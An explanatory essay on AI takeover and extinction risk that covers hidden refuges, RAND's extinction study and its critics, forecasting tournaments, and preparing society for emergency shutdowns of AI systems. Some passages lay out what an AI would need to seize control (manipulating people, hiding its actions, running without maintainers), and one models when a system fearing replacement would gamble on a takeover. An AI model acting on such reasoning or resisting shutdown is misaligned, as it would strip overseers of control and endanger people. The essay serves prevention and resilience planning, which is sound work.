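A superintelligence would be an agency risk, able to look for survivors, and a refuge is hard to hide from a careful search. Building one leaves invoices, planning documents and workers who remember the site. People have also published ideas for refuges for decades, and developers train language models on much of this kind of public writing, so a future system would probably know the standard plans.

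A refuge that could last for decades would be especially hard to hide. Jebari's shelter would use 2.5 megawatts to light its crops, and nearly all of that energy would have to escape as heat, which a searcher could detect. If the 150 occupants lived on stored food instead, they would give off only about 15 kilowatts of body heat, but their food would run out.

An intelligent adversary might also learn of a refuge before anyone moved in and tamper with the equipment, or wait until the occupants needed a spare part. The occupants would know much less about their adversary, and could not safely use a radio or the internet to find out whether it was still searching.

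If a superintelligence's ordinary activities made Earth uninhabitable, even people hiding in remote places would die, without being targeted or searched for. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, argues in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* that an AI that controlled the world without opposition could expand its industry exponentially, and much faster than human economies grow. It might cover the land with factories and power plants, or take the planet apart for raw materials.

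Waste heat gives a sense of how quickly this could happen. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Let S be the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and W the heat that machines release from any other source of energy. A simple estimate of the warming in degrees Celsius is

ΔT ≈ 288 × ((1 + W/S)^(1/4) − 1)

where 288 is Earth's average surface temperature in kelvin. S is about 6,000 times humanity's present energy use. If energy use grew 600-fold, W/S would be 0.1 and Earth would warm by about 7 °C. If it grew 6,000-fold, the warming would exceed 50 °C. Starting from today's level, an economy that doubled its energy use every year would cause 7 °C of warming in a little over nine years and 50 °C in under thirteen. At 2 per cent growth a year, even 7 °C would take more than 300 years. An AI might build in space instead, or limit the heat to protect its own equipment, but machines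 can tolerate conditions that would kill crops.

Most refuges also depend on the danger ending. Fallout decays, and the sky eventually clears after a nuclear winter. A superintelligence might stay in control indefinitely, so it might never be safe to come out. Suppose that a refuge has a 1 per cent chance of discovery each year. Its chance of still being hidden after t years is 0.99^t, or 61 per cent after 50 years and 0.7 per cent after 500. A hundred such refuges would have about an even chance that at least one remained hidden for 500 years, and less than a 1 per cent chance for 1,000. The true odds would be worse, because a method that found one refuge would probably find others like it.

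A group that survived in a mine, or in a reserve that an AI tolerated, would have escaped extinction without regaining any say over the world. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes extinction and near-extinction from two other outcomes: loss of autonomy, in which AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices, and loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Other writers use "loss of control" more broadly, for any situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

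Refuges are meant to help rebuild civilisation, which is a problem if they are hiding from a misaligned superintelligence. AISafety.info accepts that an AI might leave remote survivors alone if they posed no threat, at least until they started to rebuild. But a civilisation that recovered could build a rival AI, so a superintelligence would have more reason to stop a refuge that was better at helping people rebuild.

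Cappelen and colleagues list four main ways humanity might survive, none of which involves hiding. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful systems did appear, their goals might not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

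These arguments assume that a superintelligence could achieve almost any goal. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at the American research organisation RAND, tested a much more sceptical hypothesis, that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected humans to be too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread for AI to kill them all, as Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They examined only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse as extinction if anyone survived.

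They examined three threats. The table combines Vermeer's account with the passages from the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Scenario | What makes it hard to kill everyone | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone, irradiate all farmland or produce as much ash as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
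| Engineered pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them afterwards | Possible, but the researchers could not say how likely |
| Geoengineering with powerful greenhouse gases | The AI would have to organise production on a huge scale and hide it from international monitors | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would help to cause it |

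Refuges matter most in the pathogen scenario. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave far more than that. A combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100 per cent lethal, but only to the people it reached. Isolated communities would then be the main thing keeping a global catastrophe from causing extinction.

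They would be much less of an obstacle to geoengineering. Vermeer writes that the gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, and that enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable, even at the poles. The study calls this scenario "a potential falsification" of its hypothesis. It also warns that an adversary could combine methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

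According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to conceal what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

An AI that lacked any of these would fail. Vermeer thinks that somebody could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

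The four barriers on this list could fail together. As a system became more capable in general, it would probably get better at deceiving people, operating industrial equipment and running robots that could replace its maintainers. Of the four, only the system's objective seems largely separate from its capability.

The RAND study is good evidence about existing weapons. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors whoever started it, and so would most diseases. The study is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because a more inventive adversary might find a conclusive route to extinction even though three researchers could not describe one.

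Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people would lose large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research, all of which would also help against human attackers.

### A reply from the Existential Risk Observatory

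In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked why an advanced AI should limit itself to the three methods that RAND's researchers had chosen. Its main objection was that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million people. An AI might need even less violence if it could manipulate people's beliefs or pay them to work for it. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

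One reader objected that this changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied extinction rather than conquest. The reply was that conquest makes extinction much easier, because a ruler can order some subjects to kill others. An AI in control would also have no need to hurry, since it could have billions of years to carry out its plans.

The Rotterdam figure leaves out the soldiers who had died in the preceding days, and the Dutch surrendered partly because they expected Germany to bomb more cities. Still, the example supports the Observatory's point that a takeover could require far fewer deaths than extinction. The Netherlands regained its independence in 1945 because Allied armies came from outside, but if an AI took over the whole world, there would be no outside army to help.

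The Observatory does not show that an AI could take over in the first place. It concedes that the debate depends on which scenarios people find plausible, and that calculation can do little to settle it.

RAND and AISafety.info also disagree about whether extinction requires intent. RAND concluded that none of its three scenarios would plausibly end in extinction unless somebody was aiming for it, whereas AISafety.info expects people to die as a side effect of industrial growth. Both could be right, because RAND looked at threats made with familiar technology while humans are still in control, and AISafety.info describes what might happen after they lose control.

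### The forecasters who expected survivors

Many professional forecasters share RAND's view that it would be hard to kill everyone. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, brought together 169 people, including subject specialists and "superforecasters" with excellent records on shorter-term questions. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Neither group changed its views much after four months of discussion, as *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports.

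One team of forecasters pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted peoples alone might number ten thousand. Others argued that an AI would have no reason to hunt down people who could not threaten it. It might be indifferent to villagers in Papua New Guinea, just as humans have not tried to exterminate raccoons.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2023), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI debate each other for eight weeks. By the end, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, and the median worried participant put it at 20 per cent. The two groups differed on four main points, including whether killing everyone would remain difficult.

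A sceptic gave the example of Iqaluit, a Canadian Arctic town of almost 10,000 people that outsiders can reach only by air or sea. Another sceptic estimated that three-quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live by subsistence farming in the countryside, which would leave more than seven million survivors even if everyone else died. Papua New Guinea is the better example because Iqaluit generates its electricity from imported diesel, so its people might survive an attack elsewhere and then run short of fuel.

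The worried participants replied that the world might have changed by the time an AI was ready to act. One expected a period of very rapid growth, in which an AI became popular enough to reshape society until few people lived anywhere inaccessible. Another thought that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could cause extinction using only the equivalent of a small laboratory. They also argued that humans' failure to think of a method offered little reassurance, since a superintelligence would be better at finding one.

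The sceptics mainly doubted that AI would cause a disaster on this scale this century at all, and most of their disagreement with the worried group had little to do with whether remote villages would survive one. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics said 1 per cent and the worried group said 32 per cent. If the groups had differed only over whether a few million people would survive, their answers should have been close.

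The tournament's figures suggest that even superforecasters thought survivors would have unusual trouble with AI. They gave AI a 2.13 per cent chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction, which implies that about 18 per cent of AI catastrophes would kill everyone. They considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely, at 4 per cent, but put the chance of extinction from it at roughly a tenth of AI's, implying that only one or two nuclear catastrophes in a hundred would kill everyone. Dividing medians is a rough method, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction from AI came mostly from c and g, the chances that a catastrophe starts and becomes global, and much less from e, the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone.

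It is unclear how much weight these forecasts deserve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the tournament's answers to 38 short-term questions with what had happened by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both underestimated progress in AI. These results give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' figure to the specialists', and some reason to think both groups expected powerful AI too late.

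The definitions also left out one of the most important outcomes here. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a million years in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. Billions of people living comfortably under an AI's permanent rule would not have counted. Yet both groups expected AI to eventually displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the worried participants and 2450 for the sceptics. Some participants might have welcomed this, but people who had gone into a refuge to escape it would hardly consider it a recovery.

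### Refuges in four scenarios

People who discuss hiding from AI often have different events in mind, and refuges would help much more in some than in others.

If a superintelligence had taken over the world and either wanted everyone dead or wanted the whole planet for its own purposes, refuges would be close to worthless. They might delay the last deaths by years or decades, which would matter to the people inside, but the delay would help the species only if something could still stop the AI. The difficulties RAND identified would mostly be gone, because the AI would already control the factories and would no longer need human maintainers. The type of refuge, whether a mine, an island or a submarine, would make little difference. Before a takeover, money would do far more good if spent on making one less likely than on building refuges.

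An AI might seize power without wanting to kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a misaligned takeover would kill a large fraction of humanity, but that extinction is unlikely. It describes itself as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths was closer to 50 per cent than to 99.

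One reason for hope is that sparing people could take relatively few of an AI's resources. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that collected all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. If it cared even slightly about humans, it might do so. But even that tiny share carries nearly 9,000 times as much energy as humanity uses, and an AI that cared only slightly might prefer to take it. The AI would also have to build its first factories on Earth, so sparing the planet could slow its expansion when speed mattered most.

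Food stocks and shelters could save many lives if fighting or a breakdown in trade accompanied the takeover. Afterwards, people's safety would depend on the AI's goals, and a well-armed bunker with its own workshops might attract more suspicion than an ordinary town. No refuge would give its occupants back control. Redwood Research adds that most people should act much the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25 or 90 per cent of humanity. That seems right for anyone deciding how hard to work on prevention, since both figures are appalling.

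**A failed takeover by weaker systems.** AI systems might also try to seize control before they could keep it. They could badly damage power grids, communications or public health while still lacking some of the abilities on RAND's list. Their most serious weakness would be their dependence on people. The RAND researchers expected that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down." Meta's training of Llama often stopped unexpectedly, which suggests that a data centre would not run at full strength for long without repairs.

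Waiting would then help the survivors, whereas against a superintelligence it would hurt them. An island that could feed itself, or a town with its own power and a few months of supplies, might only have to outlast the machines. But if everybody just hid, any surviving copy of the system could start again once the power came back. Engineers would have to find the copies, shut down the affected systems and keep essential services going in the meantime. Widespread preparation of this kind would help more than a few isolated groups would, especially since extinction would already be unlikely.

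This scenario may also come soonest. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios added that AI agents had recently acted on their own in harmful ways. A system improving in all these abilities could attempt a takeover well before it could complete one.

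**War or disease that AI helps to cause.** The last possibility does not require a misaligned AI. A government could give AI a role in decisions about nuclear weapons, or false information produced by AI could convince leaders that an attack was coming. The RAND researchers considered both, along with an AI that gained unauthorised control of the weapons. AI could also help a small group make a pathogen. Islands, public shelters and stocks of respirators are meant for these same disasters, and should work about as well when AI has contributed to the cause. They also become more valuable, because AI's main effect is to make such disasters more likely.

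Sutskever's proposed bunker fits this scenario better than the others, since he reportedly wanted it for protection from people who would fight over the technology. Human attackers helped by AI might still search for survivors, but they would have to stay fed, healthy and united for as long as the search lasted, and they could catch the disease they had released.

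## Keeping society running when AI systems must be shut down

A town that outlasted a failed AI takeover would protect its people where they live. A country could try to do the same by ensuring that food, electricity and medical care would continue if the authorities had to switch off AI systems, or the data centres and networks that run them. How hard this would be depends on how heavily people already rely on those systems, which a run of failures in November 2026 partly showed.

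### A week of outages

Microsoft's email and office software failed for almost 24 hours on 12 November (EconoTimes, *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking*, 2026). More than 450 million users could not send or receive email (McMillan, *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, 2026). The next day, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years, and airlines cancelled 12,462 flights. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and the National Security Agency lost an internal network that carries classified information on 17 November.

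*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or a common cause. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing that summer, and said that AI was not responsible. AI played an indirect part at the NSA. It had helped to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not restarted properly after staff patched those flaws.

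The outages are evidence that society depends on these systems, but not that AI is dangerous. They were also milder than a deliberate shutdown would be, because each organisation repaired its own fault while nearly everything else still worked. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024, by contrast, hit many organisations at once. In an emergency shutdown, email, payments and air traffic control might all stop on the same day, and nobody could promise when they would return.

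### When regaining control is costly and when it is impossible

Gruetzemacher published a framework for such emergencies in May 2026. When regaining control would be extremely costly but possible, it recommends that governments have plans to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. No such plan can help when regaining control would be impossible, so engineers need to identify these scenarios beforehand and change the infrastructure to make recovery possible, even if it would still be very costly.

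Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial events, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones. In an accident, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money faster than people could intervene, or a society might depend on AI for so long that it forgot how to manage without it. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading after a sharp fall, because officials can reset them quickly. An adversarial system could adapt, so officials would have to keep each restriction in place until they were sure the threat had gone.

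The framework has three classes of containment. The first two columns below follow Gruetzemacher, and the third gives the main needs each class would create.

| Class | What the authorities would restrict | What people would need in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Ordinary backups for its customers |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, some robots | Ways to pay, order goods and call for help without the internet |
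| 2 | Electricity and production over wide areas | Food, water, heat, medicines and power for medical equipment |

Under Gruetzemacher's rule, leaders should order a given class of shutdown only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the shutdown would cause. A Class 2 shutdown could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

A shutdown could also last a long time, because the danger would return if engineers restored services before removing the threat. The surest remedy would be to replace all the network and computing equipment, though Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would do so unless the damage had been close to existential. Before full recovery, a country could plausibly have electricity but no internet, perhaps for months, and few emergency plans for storms or floods would suit that situation.

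### Hardening infrastructure

The framework's first use of resilience is to keep recovery possible. Gruetzemacher suggests, for example, that autonomous robots should stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation, and that staff should be able to switch off a large power plant by hand, whatever has happened to its software.

This approach builds on a 2025 RAND study, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, in which Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose defences based on mathematical and physical limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. In their example, Alice sends Bob a secret message and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan grows more capable, Alice and Bob store their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and finally use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. No computer can break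 a one-time pad by calculation, so AIvan would have to steal the key or manipulate a person. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to slow attackers down and make them easier to detect, but they don't expect perfect security.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the study, argues that human attackers have already defeated some of the safeguards the study recommends. For example, the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian centrifuges that had no connection to the internet. The commentary adds that an AI could turn weapons, water supplies, nuclear plants and self-driving cars against people, and that securing all of them could take years.

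These are good reasons to doubt that today's safeguards would stop a superintelligence. They are weaker objections to Gruetzemacher's more limited aim. Less capable systems will probably attempt harmful things first, and a manual switch might stop one of them even if a superintelligence could get around it. But hardening also carries risks. Work meant to make the NSA's network safer caused it to go down.

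### Making a shutdown survivable

The second use of resilience is to reduce the harm that a shutdown would do, so that leaders would dare to order one. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an incident would kill L people if nobody stopped it, that a shutdown would kill H people and has a chance s of working, and that leaders think the incident is real with probability p. A shutdown saves lives on average if

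p > H / (sL)

If L were 100 million, H were 20 million and s were one-half (all invented figures), leaders would need to be at least 40 per cent sure. If better preparation reduced the deaths from a shutdown to 2 million, they would need to be at least 4 per cent sure.

The second case would still be a hard decision for any leader. At 4 per cent confidence, 24 shutdowns in 25 would be false alarms, and each would kill 2 million people. The public would see those deaths but not the catastrophe that a correct decision had prevented. Gruetzemacher therefore asks for very high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown. This means preparation can make the decision less terrible but can't replace good detection. Preparation makes no difference to the decision in accidental events, where circuit breakers would act without anyone's approval.

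*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran in 2025 to test how officials might behave. About fifty people, a third of them current or former government officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack through vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the advisers learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

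All four groups wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. They also asked what harm their emergency measures would do, but nobody could tell them. This supports Gruetzemacher's view that leaders will want to know a shutdown is survivable. But fear of further attacks pushed the players towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones, so real leaders might order a shutdown without waiting for estimates of the harm. The players faced no real deaths, and all four groups worked through the same scenario.

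### Food, medicines, power and paper

Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. Unlike in a nuclear winter, crops would still be growing and warehouses would still be full, but moving the food would be difficult. At NASA's figure of 0.62 kilograms of dry food per person per day, a country of 50 million people needs 31,000 tonnes a day, or 1,240 loads for a 25-tonne lorry. Shops and hauliers now arrange those deliveries by computer. In a shutdown, they would need printed lists of suppliers, fuel set aside for the lorries, and some way to pay or to keep accounts until they could pay. A shutdown that lasted into the next growing season would cause the shortages of fuel, fertiliser and spare parts that worry researchers in New Zealand.

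Gruetzemacher lists medicines as a priority but leaves the details to later work. Stockpiles would help, but many drugs need electricity to stay cold. Insulin normally keeps for only about four weeks outside a refrigerator, so a pharmacy with a year's supply would also need a generator.

Electricity matters most, because water pumps, refrigerators and hospital equipment all need it. Natural gas could be almost as important in a cold country in winter. Gruetzemacher ranks power last among the kinds of infrastructure that authorities might switch off, since cutting it would probably do the most harm. If hospitals and waterworks could run without a network connection, authorities could more easily leave the power on and shut down only the data centres and networks.

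The last requirement is people who can work without AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, recommends that infrastructure operators keep older or manual ways of running their systems, even though these are less efficient and cost money to maintain. A company that redesigns a system so that it cannot function without AI will have nothing to fall back on. Jackson also suggests that households keep some money in an account that no AI agent can reach and be ready to manage alone for a few days.

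Manual methods also have to stay in use. Unused skills can disappear, as happened in the Fogbank case, and a control-room operator who has only supervised an AI may never have learned them. Regular drills, such as a day each year when a hospital works on paper, would maintain these skills and reveal which forms and telephone numbers were missing.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that redundancy can keep essential services going during a shutdown, but extra copies of the dangerous process make that process harder to stop. A paper record of prescriptions is therefore a better backup for a pharmacy's AI system than a second AI system, which engineers might have to switch off as well.

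After an AI failure, Jackson writes, local responders might have to work out which program in which building was disrupting the grid, and whether they had the legal authority to disconnect it. A power company clearing fallen trees and repairing lines after a storm doesn't face these questions. Many customers share a large data centre, so turning off the whole building could also cut off a hospital's access to its records. Jackson wants data centres to be able to isolate one customer's system and leave the rest running.

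Other RAND work from 2025 concentrates on stopping the AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better detection, clear rules for raising the alarm and faster containment, but its main recommendations don't cover keeping services open. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* finds serious limitations and risks in all of the most drastic measures, which is a further reason to prepare for their side effects.

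### Easy to support and hard to fund

Gruetzemacher argues that resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development. Some evidence suggests that strict rules are hard to pass. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts to judge 11 kinds of measure. The experts rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions as the least promising, and voluntary standards and rewards for disclosing risks as the most. But they were judging ways to make a catastrophe less likely, so their answers do not show that preparing for one would be easier. They answered in early 2025, and opinion may have changed since.

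Resilience appeals to people who don't want to slow AI development. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a more resilient AI ecosystem and say explicitly that their strategy does not aim to restrict the pace of progress. Jackson argues that resilience can help a country win. If one country gains 100 from AI and loses 40 to accidents, while a slower rival gains 80 and loses 10, the rival comes out ahead, 70 to 60. A politician who thinks an AI takeover is impossible could still accept that argument.

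However, work that nobody opposes can still go unfunded. Gruetzemacher writes that no state has acted on the research on feeding people after a catastrophe, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage a large hardening programme. Voters may be part of the reason. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about fifteen dollars of later damage.

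Some resilience measures would also meet opposition. Gruetzemacher accepts that regulating dangerous biotechnology would be harder than hardening infrastructure, and that preparing for a large shutdown would be politically difficult. Players in two of RAND's exercises worried about security and civil rights if the government required off switches in many products. An off switch for a national network is also an attractive target for hackers. The claim that resilience is easier is therefore convincing for food stocks and paper records, but much weaker for emergency powers.

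RAND paid for its 2025 exercises with its own income and gifts, including some from the grantmakers Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. AI companies have also rehearsed for cyberattacks. The US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for helping society withstand disasters, but Gruetzemacher says the public cannot tell whether its plans would work if infrastructure failed nationwide.

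In 2026, some governments spent money on supplies and buildings that would help in an AI shutdown, though they were preparing for other dangers. New Zealand's new diesel reserve is meant for late fuel shipments, but it could also keep farms and food lorries running through a shutdown if officials gave them priority. Switzerland is renewing its shelters and command posts because of war, and has long required companies to hold several months' stocks of staple foods, fuel and medicines. The Swiss stocks show that a government can sustain such preparation for decades if voters accept the reason for it.

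### Could preparation deter an AI system?

Gruetzemacher's most ambitious claim is that resilience would discourage an AI system from attempting a takeover. A system weighing its chances would have more obstacles to plan around, and it would have to take the threat of a shutdown seriously if it knew people could survive one. Snyder-Beattie makes a similar argument about defences against pathogens.

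Suppose that a system values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0, and values what it expects to get by behaving well at v. If its chance of success is w, it will make the attempt when

w > v

Resilience lowers w. If preparation cut the chance of success from 30 to 5 per cent, a system with a v of 0.1 would decide against trying. But a system that expects its developers to replace it soon, perhaps with a model that has different goals, may have a v close to zero, and then even a 5 per cent chance is worth taking. Gruetzemacher warns that such systems might take significant risks. Resilience would deter them least, unless developers could also raise v. Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of retired models might raise it, if the models believe the promise and care about being preserved.

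The model also assumes that the AI system decides whether to attack. As Gruetzemacher says, deterrence cannot prevent accidents, because no system is making that decision. A patient system might respond to better defences by behaving well until it was strong enough to overcome them, which would look the same as successful deterrence. A threat also has to be visible to deter, but publishing detailed shutdown plans would help an adversary find their weak points. Gruetzemacher cites no experiment that tests whether AI systems respond to this kind of threat. Even if they do not, food stocks and manual backups would be worth having, because they would also help in a cyberattack, a solar storm or another week of disruption like the one in November.

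## What the cases share and when prevention must come first

Food stocks and manual backups would help in many kinds of emergency, but most ways of surviving a catastrophe work against only some threats. The table compares ten of them. "For a time" means until food, power or spare parts run out. "Recovery only" means the measure would help survivors rebuild but would not keep anyone alive.

| Measure | Pandemic | Nuclear winter | Infrastructure collapse | AI takeover | What people have tested |
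|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant safety systems | No | No | Partly | Partly, beforehand | Decades of use, with shared failures such as Fukushima |
| Svalbard vaults | Recovery only | Recovery only | Recovery only | No | The loss of one genebank, near Aleppo |
| Islands | Yes, if borders close in time | A few, according to models | For a time | No | Closed borders, but not life without trade |
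| Sealed habitats | Yes | For a time | For a time | No | Eight people for two years, with outside power |
| Filtered shelters | Yes | For a time | For a time | No | Filters, separately from the rest |
| Public and private bunkers | For a time | For a time | For a time | No | A large exercise in Lucerne, which went badly |
| Space settlements | If self-sufficient | If self-sufficient | If self-sufficient | Probably not | Nothing, since none exists |
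| Copies of digital minds | Partly | Partly | No | No | Restarting AI models, but no human emulation |
| Hidden refuges | For a time | For a time | For a time | Perhaps a delay | Nothing |
| Running society without AI | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly, while a shutdown is still possible | Tabletop exercises and accidental outages |

The refuges protect best against a pandemic and worst against an AI takeover. The two measures that offer partial protection from a takeover work only before it is complete. Islands are the only refuges in the table that have outlasted a real pandemic.

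### Limits the cases share

Ten different kinds of backup ought to be less likely to fail together than ten copies of one kind, but they can still fail together if they depend on the same industries. New Zealand's tractors, the pumps in a sealed habitat, the fans in a filtered tent and the computers that would run a digital mind all need parts from a few industries. If those industries stopped, each refuge would last only until its spare parts ran out.

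If ten refuges each had an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving a catastrophe, all ten would fail in only about one catastrophe in a thousand. If there were also a 10 per cent chance of a shortage that ended every refuge, all ten would fail in about one in ten, and adding an eleventh would make almost no difference. A workshop that could make scarce parts such as bearings and seals would help more.

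Many of the measures also depend on early warning. Swiss owners have five days to clear out their basements, and an island has to close its border before the first infected traveller lands. If cases double every five days, a government that acts thirty days late faces 64 times as many infections. Other measures depend less on warning because they are already in place when a disaster begins, such as the seeds in Svalbard, people who avoid outsiders, and the permanent crew that Jebari's shelter would have.

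How much time people have to respond depends on how a catastrophe grows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that an epidemic spreads in many small steps, each of which gives people a chance to slow it. A few individuals can start a nuclear war, which leaves few chances to intervene, and an asteroid's effects are global from the beginning. They advise governments to maintain their emergency services between disasters, to prepare plans that staff can carry out quickly, and not to keep the plan for a power cut on a computer.

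The evidence for recovery is much weaker than the evidence for survival. ICARDA has needed years and help from several countries to rebuild one seed collection, and nobody has seen an industrial society recover after losing most of its people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the likelihood of a permanent collapse an open and important question. Tools and skills for rebuilding deserve much more money if survivors would probably never recover, but if they would nearly always recover, it makes more sense to concentrate on threats that could kill everyone.

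### Dividing a budget

In the formula p = c × g × e, halving c (the chance that a catastrophe starts) reduces p as much as halving e (the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone), so the best use of a budget depends on how much each halving costs.

Suppose the first four halvings of c cost 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of money, rising because people use the cheapest methods first, and the first halving of e costs 4. A budget of 11 then buys three halvings of c, for 7 units, and one of e. Together, these four halvings reduce the risk 16-fold. Spending the whole budget on prevention would still buy only three halvings, because the fourth costs 8 and only 4 units would remain.

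With a budget of 3, prevention should get everything, since the first two halvings of c each cost less than any halving of e. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading money across the layers only when there is a lot to spend. With a budget of 7, the last 4 units could buy either the third halving of c or the first of e. Both would reduce the risk of extinction equally, but halving c is better because it would also make lesser catastrophes rarer.

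If it is possible to buy part of a halving, the same costs imply that spending x on prevention divides c by 1 + x. If each further halving of e also costs twice as much as the one before, spending y on resilience divides e by 1 + y/4. The total reduction in risk is then

(1 + x)(1 + y/4)

For any budget above 3 units, this is largest when x = y + 3. Prevention gets the first 3 units, and the two layers share the rest equally. With 11 units, prevention again gets 7 and resilience gets 4. If nothing can lower e, all 11 should go to prevention, which reduces the risk 12-fold instead of 16-fold.

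An AI takeover may be close to that case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that c is 0.1, g is 0.8 and e is 0.9, which makes the risk of extinction 0.072. A large programme of hidden refuges that cut e to 0.85 would lower the risk by 0.004. Halving c would lower it by 0.036, nine times as much. Reducing the chance of a takeover attempt from 10 per cent to about 9.4 per cent would lower the risk by as much as the refuges would.

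Counting halvings is the right way to compare layers of defence against one risk, but it can mislead when comparing different risks. In the earlier example of an engineered pandemic, with a total risk of 0.0002, shelters that halved e would lower the chance of extinction by 0.0001. The weak refuge programme against AI would lower it by 40 times as much, only because the invented risk from AI is much larger. Someone choosing which to fund should therefore compare the absolute changes in p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave the division of money between risks to later work.

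### Dikes and stockpiles

Economists have studied a similar choice since Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished two ways of managing a risk besides buying insurance. Self-protection makes a loss less likely, as a burglar alarm does. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller, as a fire extinguisher does. In the terms used for catastrophes, self-protection is prevention, while self-insurance covers both response and resilience. (Many economists call both of them "prevention", including Courbage, Peter and colleagues, in *Prevention and Precaution*.)

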